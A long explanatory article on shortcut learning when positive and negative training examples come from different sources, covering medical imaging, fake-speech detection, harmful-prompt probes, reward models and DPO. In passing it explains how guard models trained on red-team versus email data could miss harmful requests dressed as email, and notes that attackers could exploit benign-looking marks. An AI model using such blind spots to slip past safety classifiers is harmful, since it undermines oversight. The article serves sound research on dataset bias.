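# When Positive and Negative Training Examples Come from Different Sources

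## What it means for data classes to have different sources

Many machine-learning systems learn to distinguish two classes from labeled examples of each, such as harmful and harmless prompts, good and bad answers, or X-rays with and without a disease. The people who assemble these examples often take the two classes from different places. Suppose the builders of a harmful-prompt detector take their harmful prompts from a red-team collection, which testers wrote to provoke a language model into misbehaving, and their harmless ones from an archive of office email. Greetings, signatures and quoted replies then occur only in the harmless class, so the detector can score almost perfectly by recognizing email. The same rule works on a test set drawn from the same two collections, so the test score will not reveal that the detector misses harmful requests pasted into emails.

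Some sources of public training data supply examples of only one class. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) pooled 18 public datasets, about 105,000 prompts in all, to train detectors of harmful requests and of attacks on language models. The 10,000 prompts from the email archive of the energy company Enron were all harmless, and the 520 from AdvBench, a list of harmful requests, were all harmful. The detectors did clearly worse on datasets left out of training than on new prompts from the training datasets, though Fomin does not claim that cues like email formatting caused the drop.

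### Terms and degrees

An example's *source* is the model, person, dataset, pipeline or period that produced it. The *intended concept* is the property the system should learn from the labels, here harmfulness. A *source artifact* is a feature that reveals the source but has no bearing on the intended concept, such as the signature at the foot of an email. A *shortcut* is a rule that predicts the label on the training data without using the intended concept, such as classifying every email as harmless. Such a rule works because of *provenance asymmetry*, a difference in the mix of sources between the positive examples (the class the system should pick out) and the negative ones.

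Asymmetry is a property of a dataset, an artifact is a property of individual examples, and a shortcut is something a trained model may or may not have learned. Evidence for one is not by itself evidence for the others. An asymmetric dataset offers no shortcut if its examples carry no trace of their source, and a model may still learn the concept even when it could use an artifact.

Asymmetry also varies in degree. If every source contributes positives and negatives in the same proportion, knowing the source doesn't help predict the label. The most asymmetric sources are *single-class sources*, whose examples all carry the same label. Fomin's pool covers the whole range. Counting two closely related sets as one, it has one dataset that is half malicious, three that are between 30 and 40 percent malicious, two that are above 90 percent malicious, six that are entirely malicious and five that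 are entirely benign.

The usual measure of how well a score separates two classes is the area under the ROC curve, or AUC. It is the probability that a randomly drawn positive example scores higher than a randomly drawn negative one, with ties counting half, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. If a share *a* of the positives and a share *b* of the negatives come from one of two sources, and the rest come from the other, a rule that uses only an example's source has an AUC of 1/2 + |*a* − *b*|/2.

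The Chinese Mammography Database, a public collection of breast X-rays in two parts, is an intermediate case. Toufah, Saad and El Hafidi (2026) report in *Label leakage through file headers* that 51 percent of the breasts in one part are malignant, compared with 98 percent in the other. The mostly malignant part holds 57 percent of all the malignant breasts but only 2 percent of the benign ones. The prefix of the patient number, which identifies only the part, therefore predicts cancer with an AUC of 0.775. If each part contained only one class, the AUC would be 1.

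### Why the asymmetry is so common

Positive examples are sometimes too rare to collect in large numbers from the same source as the negatives. *Dataset-Origin Signatures and Shortcut Learning in Screening Mammography AI* (Hajishafiezahramini, Hamilton and colleagues, 2026) used 5,997 exams from a Canadian breast-screening program, of which only 149 had suspicious findings. Adding more positives would require importing them from another source. Builders of language-model datasets face the same shortage because models rarely deceive users or help with weapons in ordinary traffic. Researchers therefore stage the behavior with special prompts and take the contrasting examples from everyday conversation. As a result, the two sets also differ in ways that come from the staging rather than the behavior.

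When models generate the training examples, the easiest way to get both good and bad answers is to use a different model for each, so an answer's label depends on which model wrote it. For example, a strong model can write the answers to imitate and a weak one the answers to avoid, or a safety-trained model can write refusals while a model without that training writes compliant answers.

Data classes can come from different sources when someone combines public datasets. Each dataset was collected for its own purpose, which often required only one class, so a later builder joins several to get both. During the COVID-19 pandemic, many groups trained networks to detect the disease on chest X-rays. According to *Machine learning applied on chest x-ray can aid in the diagnosis*, most of the published papers took their non-COVID images from a database of children aged one to five. A network can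 separate such images from those of adults with COVID-19 by recognizing children's chests, without learning any signs of the disease.

### The systems that learn from such data

A *preference pair* consists of two answers to one prompt, one marked chosen (better) and the other rejected (worse). Developers use these pairs to teach a language model which answers people want. One method first trains a *reward model* to score chosen answers above rejected ones, then uses its scores on new answers to guide the language model's training. *Direct preference optimization* (DPO) trains the language model directly on the pairs, making chosen answers more probable relative to rejected ones. When one model wrote all the chosen answers and another wrote all the rejected ones, the model being trained can meet either method's objective by favoring the first model's style. The alternative is *self-generated*,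 or on-policy, data, in which the language model being trained writes both answers. Answers from any other source are off-policy.

A *refusal* is a response in which a model declines a request. Developers teach models to refuse by pairing harmful requests with refusals and harmless requests with helpful answers. They try to avoid the side effect of *over-refusal*, where a model declines a harmless request because it resembles harmful ones seen in training.

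Many developers also run a detector alongside the model. A *guard model* is a separate classifier that labels prompts or answers as harmful or harmless. A *probe* is a much smaller classifier, usually linear, whose input is the language model's internal activations, the numbers the model computes as it processes a text. Fomin's detectors were mostly probes. Using activations instead of words does not by itself prevent a probe from relying on formatting or topic, because activations can encode these as well as intent.

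### Cases from medicine, speech and photography

Hajishafiezahramini and colleagues tested the standard remedy for rare positives. They kept the Canadian program as the only source of negatives and added abnormal exams from two other collections, the Chinese database and a set of digitized film mammograms. Every image went through the same preprocessing. On a fixed set of Canadian test exams, AUC fell from 0.737 with only Canadian training data to 0.644 with the Chinese cases added, 0.640 with the film cases and 0.620 with both. The researchers then trained the same kind of classifier to predict which of the three datasets each exam came from, and it reached an AUC of 0.9998.

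A *source classifier* predicts which source an example came from, and its near-perfect score here means that strong source artifacts survived the shared preprocessing. Adding the imported positives harmed the cancer detector in this experiment, but it is only an inference that the detector relied on those artifacts, and one of the study's own results counts against it. The researchers also built test sets in which some of the positives came from the imported collections. A detector that had learned to treat imported images as abnormal should have excelled on them, yet AUC stayed near 0.65. Part of the loss may come from the change in training cases. Each training batch held a fixed 20 positives, so every imported case replaced a local one, and the imported collections contain many plainly visible lesions, while screening exams tend to show subtle ones.

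Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) provide better evidence on that point in an older study of chest X-rays, *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*. They pooled images from Mount Sinai Hospital, where 34.2 percent were labeled as pneumonia, with images from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), where 1.2 percent were. Ranking the images by hospital alone gave an AUC of 0.861. A network trained on both hospitals reached 0.931 on the pooled test images but only 0.805 within Mount Sinai and 0.733 within the NIH. This gap suggests that much of the network's pooled score came from telling the hospitals apart. Another network, trained to identify the hospital, was correct for more than 99.9 percent of the images from these two. A metal token that technicians place in the corner of the image helped identify the hospital, but so did most other regions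 of the image.

Uniform preprocessing does not reliably remove such traces. In a mammogram collection from King Abdulaziz University, Toufah and colleagues found no suspicious image with the same pixel dimensions as any negative one. A classifier using only width, height and two values derived from them reached an AUC of 1.0 in one copy of the data and 0.979 in the public copy. After the researchers shrank every image in the public copy to one size, four simple texture measures still gave an AUC of 0.847. Separate export or cropping procedures for the two classes would produce this pattern, but the researchers did not observe how the files were created.

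Fake-speech detection is unusual because the intended concept is itself a kind of source, a human voice or a machine, but artifacts still arise. In the ASVspoof 2019 benchmark, real recordings begin and end with longer silences than synthetic ones. Müller, Dieckmann and colleagues (2021), in *Speech is Silver, Silence is Golden*, attribute this to speech-synthesizer engineers, who usually trim silence from their training recordings. A small network given only the length of the opening silence reached an equal error rate of 15.1 percent (the error rate at the setting where false alarms and misses are equally frequent; guessing gives 50). When the researchers trimmed the silence from the test recordings, a conventional detector's error rose from 7.35 to 35.32 percent.

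The length of the opening silence still helps newer systems tell real speech from fake. In *Do Layer Rankings Survive Silence Trimming?*, Elabid and Arar (2026) report a median opening silence of 0.77 seconds for real speech and 0.05 seconds for fake speech. They trained detectors on the layers of WavLM, a more recent speech model. Trimming the silence from only the test audio raised the error by 6.3 to 19.9 percentage points, depending on the layer. In a second dataset, of recordings of public figures, the fakes have the longer opening silence, and a classifier that used silence alone did no better than guessing and sometimes worse.

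The best-known image case is the photograph collection PASCAL VOC 2007. *Analyzing Classifiers* (Bach, Montavon and colleagues, 2015) compared an older kind of classifier with a deep neural network on it, and the two recognized horses almost equally well, with average precision of 80.45 and 81.60 percent. *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) then mapped which pixels drove the decisions. For certain horse pictures, the older classifier relied mainly on a source tag in the lower left corner, which was present on about one fifth of the horse images. Cutting the tag out weakened the classifier's decision, and pasting it onto a picture of a Ferrari changed the answer from "car" to "horse". The deep network did not rely on the tag despite its similar score, and its decision hardly changed when the tag was removed.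 The tags were copyright watermarks on pictures crawled from the photo site Flickr, and *Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2019) notes that organizers and participants overlooked them for many years.

Textbooks often illustrate the problem with a different, undocumented story, in which the US Army trained a neural network to find tanks in photographs and it learned to tell cloudy days from sunny ones. *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend*, an essay that collects decades of retellings, finds no primary source, and the versions disagree on whether the network relied on the weather, the time of day or the way the film was developed. The story probably grew out of a speculative question that the computer scientist Edward Fredkin asked a speaker at a conference in the 1960s.

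### Neither wrong labels nor class imbalance

Provenance asymmetry can occur without labeling mistakes. The labels in the Chinese Mammography Database come from biopsies, but the patient-number prefix still predicts them with an AUC of 0.775, and rechecking every label would not change that. Careless annotators can also mislabel examples that all come from one source, which produces wrong labels without asymmetry. Both problems can occur together. Zech and colleagues note that their software for reading Mount Sinai's reports counted pneumonia as present whenever a radiologist raised it as a possibility, a looser standard than at the other hospitals. Part of the gap in pneumonia rates may therefore come from labeling.

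Class imbalance, in which one class greatly outnumbers the other, is also distinct from a difference in sources, as an experiment in the same study shows. Zech and colleagues drew several training cohorts of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital, and fixed the overall pneumonia rate at 5 percent in each cohort. They varied only how the cases were divided between the hospitals. When the rate was 5 percent at each hospital, AUC was 0.739 on test images from the two training hospitals and 0.732 on images from a third hospital system, in Indiana. When the rate was 9.9 percent at Mount Sinai and 0.1 percent at the NIH, AUC rose to 0.899 on test images from the training hospitals and fell to 0.641 on those from Indiana.

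The Canadian screening data are severely imbalanced, with 149 suspicious exams among 5,997, but both classes came from a single program. Adding positives from elsewhere reduces the imbalance, but the two classes no longer share a single source.

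## How training picks up the source of an example

Text from a language model usually carries clear traces of its source. In *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025) trained classifiers to identify which model wrote a text. They gave the same prompts to five chat models from 2024 (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Grok-2, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3) and collected 11,000 answers from each. They then fine-tuned a text-embedding model, a network that turns text into a list of numbers, on 10,000 answers per model. The classifier identified the right model for 97.1 percent of the remaining answers, compared with 20 percent for guessing. With only two candidate models, accuracy was between 97.2 and 99.9 percent.

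Closely related models are harder to tell apart. The classifier was right 59.8 percent of the time among four sizes of Qwen2.5, compared with 25 percent for guessing. It was right 96.8 percent of the time when separating the base and instruction-trained versions of one Qwen model. It could barely distinguish answers that a single model produced under different sampling settings, with at most 59.6 percent accuracy between two settings.

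The marks also carry over from one kind of prompt to another. Classifiers that learned to tell four small open models apart on one collection of prompts scored between 88.3 and 99.1 percent on three other collections, which included real user conversations. A model that learns to recognize a source in training will therefore probably recognize it on new topics.

Sun and colleagues altered the five chat models' answers and retrained the classifier on each altered version to find out which features of an answer identify the model that wrote it.

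| Text given to the classifier | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Full answer | 97.1 |
| Punctuation and formatting removed | 95.1 |
| The same, with the words in random order | 88.9 |
| The same, with the letters in random order | 39.1 |
| Formatting only, with a placeholder for all other text | 73.1 |
| Paraphrase by another model | 91.4 |
| Translation into Chinese | 91.8 |
| One-paragraph summary | 58.1 |

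Most of the information about which model wrote an answer is in its word choice. A linear classifier using only single words and word pairs identified the model with 85.5 percent accuracy. GPT-4o tended to use "certainly" and "overall", while Claude tended to use "according to" and "based on", and used "the" and "and" less often than the other models. The first token of an answer (a word or piece of a word) was enough for about 50 percent accuracy. Paraphrases and translations keep almost all of the information, so part of it must come from what a model says and how much detail it gives.

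### Kinds of source artifact

Length and layout are the most familiar artifacts. *DynaCF* (2026), which proposes a training method against shortcuts in reward models, lists response length, formatting, verbosity, markers of confidence and template-like expressions among the features that these models favor over quality. Instructing the generator to avoid such artifacts helps only a little. When Sun and colleagues told the four small models to answer in one paragraph of at most 100 words, accuracy fell only from 96.3 to 93.0 percent, and an instruction to use plain text brought it to 91.4 percent.

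Stock openings and favorite words can be very strong cues. *UNMASK* (2026), a study of shortcuts in text classifiers, reports surface patterns that separate chosen from rejected answers. In its math data, the phrase "let me help you solve this step by step" multiplied the odds that an answer was chosen by 22.7. In its data on factual accuracy, section headings multiplied those odds by 2.83, while adjectives such as "renowned" and "notable" pointed toward rejection. These patterns are not always source artifacts, since working step by step may itself improve a solution. Others are accidents of topic, such as the names of the Harry Potter school houses, which were a sign of a chosen answer in another part of the data.

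Collection dates and text encoding leave traces that a reader might never notice. If someone collected the harmful prompts in 2023 and the harmless ones in 2026, only the harmless ones can mention products released in between. One scraper may keep curly quotation marks while another converts them to straight ones, or one file may end every entry with a line break. Such traces can reveal an example's class, as image dimensions did in the mammogram collection from King Abdulaziz University.

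Some datasets pass a check for such artifacts. In *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), a benchmark of whether reward models respect individual users' preferences, chosen answers had 1.6 to 1.8 times as much word overlap with the user's criteria as rejected ones. The reward models' preferences persisted after another model paraphrased every answer. This is good evidence against dependence on exact phrasing, but weaker evidence against dependence on deeper cues such as the amount of detail, because paraphrasing barely hid the author in Sun and colleagues' experiment.

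### The score that minimizes the loss

Consider a classifier that gives each example *x* a score *s*(*x*) and converts it into a probability of the positive class with the logistic function σ(*s*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*s*)). The usual training loss is −log σ(*s*) for a positive example and −log(1 − σ(*s*)) for a negative one. Let *p*₊(*x*) be the probability of drawing *x* from the positive class and *p*₋(*x*) the probability of drawing it from the negative class. If the classes are equally large, the expected loss at *x* is proportional to

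−*p*₊(*x*) log σ(*s*) − *p*₋(*x*) log(1 − σ(*s*)).

Setting the derivative with respect to *s* to zero gives σ(*s*) = *p*₊(*x*)/(*p*₊(*x*) + *p*₋(*x*)), and so the best possible score is

*s*(*x*) = log [*p*₊(*x*) / *p*₋(*x*)].

In this formula, every difference between the two classes affects the score, whether it comes from the intended concept or from something else, such as the sources of the examples.

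When each example reveals its source, the score splits into two parts:

*s*(*x*) = log [share of positives from this source / share of negatives from this source] + log [*p*(*x* | source, positive) / *p*(*x* | source, negative)].

The left term depends only on the source. The right term compares positives and negatives from the same source, so the intended concept can show up there. The mostly malignant part of the Chinese Mammography Database supplies 57 percent of the malignant examples and 2 percent of the benign ones. After balancing the classes, an optimal classifier would start from log(0.57/0.02), or about 3.3, for every image in that part and from about −0.8 for every image in the other, before considering any tissue. The source term is zero when each source supplies the same share of both classes, and infinite for a source that supplies only one class.

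Reward models learn from comparisons instead of labels on single examples, but the result is the same. The standard model of comparisons, the Bradley–Terry model, gives an answer *y* to prompt *x* a score *r*(*x*, *y*). The probability that answer *a* beats answer *b* is σ(*r*(*x*, *a*) − *r*(*x*, *b*)). Training minimizes the average of −log σ(*r*(*x*, chosen) − *r*(*x*, rejected)). *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026) describes this as logistic regression on reward differences.

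Now suppose that one generator writes every chosen answer, with distribution *p*₊(*y*|*x*), and another independently writes every rejected answer, with distribution *p*₋(*y*|*x*). Take any two answers *a* and *b* to the same prompt. The pair occurs with *a* chosen with probability *p*₊(*a*)*p*₋(*b*), and with *b* chosen with probability *p*₊(*b*)*p*₋(*a*). The loss on this pair is lowest when the predicted odds equal the actual odds, that is, when

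*r*(*a*) − *r*(*b*) = log [*p*₊(*a*)/*p*₋(*a*)] − log [*p*₊(*b*)/*p*₋(*b*)].

One scoring rule satisfies this for all pairs at once:

*r*(*x*, *y*) = log [*p*₊(*y*|*x*) / *p*₋(*y*|*x*)] + *c*(*x*).

The term *c*(*x*) can be any function of the prompt. It cancels whenever the model compares two answers to the same prompt, so the data can't determine it, as Zhao proves. Apart from this term, the optimal reward model is the likelihood ratio of the two generators, which is the best possible statistic for detecting which of them wrote a text.

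This detector can produce extreme odds because the log ratio of a text is the sum of its tokens' log ratios. If tokens in the chosen generator's answers have an average log ratio of only 0.05 in that generator's favor, a 300-token answer has a total log ratio of 15, which corresponds to odds of about three million to one. Sun and colleagues' classifiers also improved as they received more of each answer, leveling off after about 256 tokens.

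Differences in quality also contribute to the ratio, but their contribution may be small. Suppose the chosen generator is correct 90 percent of the time and the rejected one 60 percent, and style and correctness are independent within each generator. Correctness then adds log(0.9/0.6), or 0.41, to a right answer, and log(0.1/0.4), or −1.39, to a wrong one. A wrong answer in the chosen generator's style, which contributes 15, still scores 13.61, far above the −14.59 of a right answer whose style contributes −15.

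A good fit to such data is not evidence that the reward model has captured human preferences. People can prefer *a* to *b*, *b* to *c* and *c* to *a*. *Direct Density Ratio Optimization* (2025) proves that no Bradley–Terry score can reproduce such a cycle when each answer beats the next with the same probability, unless that probability is one half. The three score differences would have to be equal, but they must sum to zero. Two independent generators never produce a cycle, because each answer has a fixed likelihood ratio. The Bradley–Terry model therefore describes generator detection exactly but only approximates human judgment.

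The derivation extends to DPO. DPO uses the same comparison loss but defines the reward through the language model itself, as β log [π(*y*|*x*)/π_ref(*y*|*x*)]. Here π is the model in training, π_ref is a frozen copy from before training, and β is a constant that sets how costly it is to move away from that copy. Substituting the optimal reward gives

π(*y*|*x*) ∝ π_ref(*y*|*x*) · [*p*₊(*y*|*x*)/*p*₋(*y*|*x*)]^(1/β).

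In *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025) prove this result for independently drawn chosen and rejected answers, without assuming that any human preference follows the Bradley–Terry model. In *Differential Information*, Won, Lee and colleagues (2025) reach a closely related result. To check it on synthetic data, they drew chosen items from one distribution and rejected items from another, then trained on the pairs. The learned distribution converged to the normalized ratio of those two distributions.

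If β is 1 and the frozen copy wrote the rejected answers, the copy's probabilities cancel and the optimal model reproduces the chosen generator exactly, including its habits as well as its knowledge. Pan and colleagues used a β of 0.1 in their experiments, which raises the ratio of chosen to rejected probabilities to the tenth power. Suppose two answers differ only in their opening. The first opening is twice as common among chosen answers as among rejected ones, and the second is equally common in both. The optimal model's odds of using the first opening over the second are then 2¹⁰, or 1,024, times the frozen copy's odds. Actual training uses finite data and small steps, so it moves in this direction but stops long before this point.

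### Two cues of unequal strength

A source cue can outweigh a concept cue. Suppose a harmful-prompt detector has two yes-or-no cues, and the harmful and harmless classes are equally large. The concept cue, such as a rough reading of the user's intent, is right 80 percent of the time. The source cue, such as an email signature, is right 99 percent of the time. If the cues are independent given the label, their log-odds add. The concept cue then contributes log(0.8/0.2), or 1.39, for or against harm, and the source cue contributes log(0.99/0.01), or 4.60.

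For a harmful prompt that triggers the concept cue but carries the benign source's mark, the score is 1.39 − 4.60 = −3.21, which corresponds to a harm probability of about 4 percent. A harmless prompt with the harmful source's mark gets 96 percent. The concept cue can't outweigh the source cue in either direction, so at a threshold of 50 percent the detector makes the same decisions as one that uses the source alone.

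The probability for that harmful prompt falls quickly as the source cue becomes more reliable:

| Source cue is right in training | Its weight (log-odds) | Harm probability of a harmful prompt with the benign mark |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 1.39 | 50% |
| 90% | 2.20 | 31% |
| 99% | 4.60 | 4% |
| 99.9% | 6.91 | 0.4% |
| 100% | no finite value | tends to 0 |

When the source separates the classes perfectly, no finite weight on the source cue minimizes the loss. If the cue alone gives each example a score of *w* toward the correct class, the loss on each example is log(1 + e^(−*w*)), which falls as *w* increases. The weight stays finite only if something limits training, such as early stopping or a penalty on large weights.

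### Which cue training finds first

The optimum is where training would end with unlimited data and time. The path to it also matters, because developers stop early and a model may fit the labels before it has learned every useful cue. In the two-cue example, starting from zero weights, the downhill slope of the loss is 0.49 for the source cue and 0.30 for the concept cue. The source cue predicts the label more often, so its weight grows about 1.6 times as fast at first.

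A neural network also represents some cues more clearly than others. If a linear classifier receives one cue at twice the amplitude of another, equally reliable cue, the stronger cue's contribution to the score initially grows four times as fast, because its weight gets twice the gradient and each unit of weight has twice the effect. Source artifacts tend to have this advantage. A network can easily detect an answer's opening or its headings from a few tokens, while the correctness of medical advice depends on the whole answer and on facts outside it. The concept can have the advantage instead when a pretrained model already represents it clearly and the artifact is subtle.

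Once a model can fit the labels using the easy cue, further training teaches it little else. Zhao's derivation of the DPO gradient shows why. Each pair's update is scaled by 1 − σ(margin), where the margin is the model's current score difference between the chosen and rejected answers. When the source alone produces a large margin, this factor is close to zero, so the model learns little even from pairs that could have taught it the concept.

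In the two-cue example, if the source cue is always right and the concept cue is right 80 percent of the time, gradient descent increases the source weight without limit. The concept weight levels off at log 2, or 0.69, half of what it would reach if the concept cue were the only one. The model still learns something about the concept, but the concept's share of the score shrinks as training continues. Some alternatives to DPO set a finite target for the margin instead of pushing it ever higher. This limits the model's confidence, but a source cue can produce a finite margin as easily as an unlimited one.

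None of this guarantees that a model will adopt the shortcut, as the deep network that ignored the watermarks on the horse pictures shows.

### When the source cue does no damage

A source cue causes errors only when its relation to the label changes between training and use. If a company filters messages from the same two channels that supplied its training data, and one channel still produces nearly all of the abuse, the filter would be worse if it ignored the channel. The cue starts to cause errors when abuse moves to the other channel, or when attackers learn which marks make a message look harmless.

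The source cue can also be the same for every input at the time of use. Suppose every prompt that reaches the two-cue detector carries the benign mark. The detector then misses every harmful prompt at the 50 percent threshold, because even those that trigger the concept cue get a harm probability of only 4 percent. But the mark doesn't change how the detector ranks these prompts. The AUC among them is 0.80, the same as the concept cue would achieve alone, and a lower threshold makes the detector useful again. A reward model benefits in the same way when it compares two answers by the same author, because the source term is equal for both and cancels out. The term doesn't fully cancel if one answer resembles the chosen generator's style more closely than the other.

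Sometimes the difference between sources is mostly what the developer wants to teach. *Dr. SoW* (2024) uses the likelihood ratio of a strong language model over a weak one as a reward, in place of human annotation, and reports good results from tuning smaller models on the resulting preferences. The method also supplements the ratio with guidance for particular domains, such as safety or code and math. A ratio between generators can therefore be a useful measure of quality, to the extent that it reflects what the stronger model does better rather than its writing style.

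If developers want a model to imitate the chosen generator, learning its style is at worst a side effect. Imitation reliably transfers style. Sun and colleagues fine-tuned one copy of a Qwen model on answers from Llama and another on answers from Gemma, and a classifier could then tell the copies' answers apart with 98.9 percent accuracy. When they fine-tuned a Llama and a Gemma model on the same ChatGPT dialogues, a classifier's accuracy at telling these two models' answers apart fell from 96.5 to 59.8 percent.

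### Why the usual test set cannot distinguish the rules

In the earlier example of red-team prompts and office email, a rule that flags harmful requests and a rule that flags everything except email agree on every training and test example. The two rules would disagree on harmful emails and harmless red-team-style prompts, but neither collection contains any.

Accuracy, AUC and calibration depend only on a model's outputs and the labels on the test examples. Two rules with identical outputs on those examples get identical results on all three, even if they would differ on other data. A larger test set only adds more examples on which the rules agree, and repeating the random split between training and test data has the same limitation.

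A few exceptions in the data are only a limited help in telling whether a classifier has learned the intended rule or just detects the source. If the source predicts the label 99 percent of the time, it predicts the wrong label for about ten prompts in a test set of 1,000. A classifier that detects only the source would still score about 99 percent, which most builders would take as success. Telling the two rules apart requires looking at those ten prompts separately or collecting many more like them.

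The same limitation applies to reward models. Zhao recommends judging them by accuracy on held-out pairs, calibration and downstream behavior. If one generator wrote every chosen answer in the held-out pairs, as in the training pairs, a reward model that only detects the generator passes the accuracy and calibration checks. Downstream behavior can reveal the problem, as can test pairs in which the source no longer predicts the better answer.

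### Creating a source preference on purpose

In *Source Preference in the Wild*, Song, Park and colleagues (2026) ran a test of the latter kind. They used DPO to train three language models of 8 to 9 billion parameters to pick the better of two products for a shopper's request. In each training pair, the better product met exactly one more of the shopper's requirements than the other, and this alone determined the label. They replaced the real shop names with invented ones, such as Kelto and Varnis.

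The training set had three versions that differed only in how shop names were assigned. Each had 5,000 pairs, with the same products, requests and labels. One shop, the target, was attached to the better product in 50 percent of pairs in the balanced version, 80 percent in the aligned version and 20 percent in the reversed version. Every pair appeared in both orders, so a product's position could not reveal the answer.

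Each test pair contained two products that satisfied the same requirements. Each pair appeared with both assignments of the shop names and in both orders, so a model that ignored the names would pick the target half the time. Before training and after balanced training, the models picked the target in 49.4 to 51.0 percent of cases. After aligned training they picked it in 70.1 to 75.1 percent, and after reversed training in 24.5 to 28.5 percent. Because nothing else differed between the training sets, the pairing of shop and label must have caused the preference.

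The experiment also shows that a model can learn a shortcut that is less accurate than the concept. In the aligned data, the shop name matched the better product 80 percent of the time, whereas the requirements always determined the label. A model that could apply the requirements perfectly would have gained nothing from the name. All three models used the name anyway, probably because reading it is easier than checking two product descriptions against a list of requirements.

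Training with real shop names could also weaken or reverse a preference the models already had. The three models initially favored Amazon over eBay, Etsy and AliExpress, choosing it in 53.7 to 62.7 percent of equally good pairs. Balanced training brought this rate to between 49.7 and 51.9 percent. Aligned training raised it to between 78.0 and 82.5 percent, and reversed training lowered it to between 17.7 and 25.3 percent.

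These shop names were printed in the prompt, so the experiment tests an explicit label more than a writing style that a model must first recognize. But explicit labels matter in practice. Song and colleagues also studied 12 models working as search agents, and swapped the displayed web addresses of pairs of products that met the same requirements. Every model chose the same shopping result more often when it appeared under a preferred source's address, by 19 to 65 percentage points. Among the most frequent sources, the models also tended to prefer those whose items satisfied more requirements on average, with a correlation of 0.78 for shopping, 0.60 for accommodation and 0.68 for scholarly papers. We would expect this if the agents had learned the preference from data like the aligned set, but the researchers had no access to the agents' training data and can't confirm it.

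### Sentence templates tied to subject domains

Models can learn to associate an artifact with a source even when there are no positive and negative classes. *Learning the Wrong Lessons* (Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues, 2025) studies sentence templates, which it defines as sequences of parts of speech such as adverb, verb, noun. The subject domain of a fact corresponds to the source, and the template corresponds to the artifact.

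The researchers fine-tuned OLMo-2 language models with 1, 7 and 13 billion parameters on 21,606 statements of facts from Wikipedia. Each kind of fact had its own template. For example, a place and its country always appeared in sentences like "X is generally understood to have a fundamental association with Y". They kept the wording neutral so that only the sentence structure indicated the kind of fact. They then asked the models to complete facts in the familiar template and in templates used for other kinds of fact.

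The instruction-trained models completed 92 to 94 percent of the facts correctly in the familiar template, but only 40 to 51 percent when the same kinds of fact appeared in another domain's template. Simple memorization of the pairs can't explain this drop, because a model that had stored "Paris, France" independently of the sentence would have answered equally well in both templates. The largest model lost 54 percentage points and the smallest lost 51, so greater size did not help.

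Changing the meaning mattered much less than changing the template. When the researchers replaced key words with antonyms but kept the sentence structure, the models still gave the original answer 90 to 93 percent of the time, about as often as with synonyms. But when the researchers filled the template with random words of the right parts of speech, accuracy fell to between 13 and 24 percent, so the models also needed a reasonably fluent sentence.

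Shaib and colleagues looked for the same pattern in models they had not trained on the artificial data, using templates from FlanV2, a public collection of instruction-training tasks. When classifying the sentiment of tweets, with synonyms in place of the original words, OLMo-2-7B scored 85 percent in templates associated with the task and 48 percent in others. GPT-4o scored 69 and 36 percent, and Llama-4-Maverick scored 33 percent in both. Only OLMo-2 is known to have trained on these tasks, and the researchers call their results for the other models speculative.

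The method may also exaggerate the drop. The researchers could not observe which templates each example appeared with in training, so they counted a template as familiar if the model answered correctly with its original wording. A model that is only sensitive to phrasing would tend to do better on templates selected this way, even if it had never linked them to a domain. The fine-tuning experiment doesn't have this problem, because the researchers assigned the templates themselves.

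## Preference pairs whose two answers come from different models

Some developers ask a judge which answer in a pair is better. Others always label one model's answers as better. The *student*, the model that trains on the pairs, may have written one of the answers, both or neither.

### Common recipes

The simplest method takes chosen answers from a strong model and rejected ones from a weak model. *More is Less* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of Intel's public dataset orca_dpo_pairs, in which GPT-4 wrote the chosen answers and a 13-billion-parameter Llama model wrote the rejected ones. A common variant takes the rejected answers from the model being trained, on the reasoning that it should learn from its own mistakes.

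People can also write the chosen answers. In *From Normative Frameworks to Alignment Data*, Sencar, Beka and colleagues (2026) built 5,386 pairs in Arabic and English to teach a framework of Islamic ethics. Experts wrote the chosen answer in 91 percent of the pairs, and language models wrote the rejected answers. A language model then corrected the grammar and formatting of the experts' answers, which may have left traces of its style in the chosen answers only. Adding the pairs to a training run that already included the experts' example answers made little difference. Assessors preferred the model trained with the pairs in 28.0 percent of judgments and the model trained without them in 20.9 percent, a difference that was not statistically significant. The pairs made up less than 3 percent of the preference data in that run, so this is a weak test of the method.

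A third method collects answers from a pool of models and has a judge rank them. UltraFeedback, a widely used dataset, contains answers from four of 17 models for each prompt. Any model can then provide the chosen or the rejected answer, although the stronger models' answers are still chosen more often. Finally, the student can write all the answers itself, with a reward model picking the best as chosen and the worst as rejected. Both answers then come from the same model, so the source doesn't indicate which answer was chosen.

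Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, calculate how well a single habit, such as using headings, predicts the label when two fixed models write all the pairs. Suppose a share *p*_c of the chosen model's answers and a share *p*_r of the rejected model's answers have the habit. A rule that looks only at the habit, and guesses at random when both answers have it or neither does, finds the chosen answer with accuracy 1/2 + |*p*_c − *p*_r|/2. The same formula gives the AUC of a rule that uses only the source. With shares of 90 and 40 percent, the accuracy is 75 percent, and collecting more pairs does not lower it. Differences within each subject can also cancel out across the whole dataset. If the shares are 90 and 40 percent for math prompts but 40 and 90 percent for coding prompts, headings predict nothing overall, but a student that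 can distinguish math from code can still use them to reach 75 percent accuracy on both.

When a judge labels answers pooled from several models, a writing habit stops predicting the label if the judge ignores it and it is no more common in good answers than in bad ones. But if stronger models tend to write longer answers, length still predicts the label no matter how many models contribute.

### Seven recipes compared on safety

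Wang and colleagues compared the recipes on six student models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, two each from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families. They first trained all six on the same 100,000 example answers, half of them from a safety dataset. For the preference stage, they fixed a set of 10,000 prompts and changed only the answer pairs. They ran this comparison once with general prompts from UltraFeedback and once with prompts from SafeRLHF, a safety dataset in which people compared answers by several Alpaca models.

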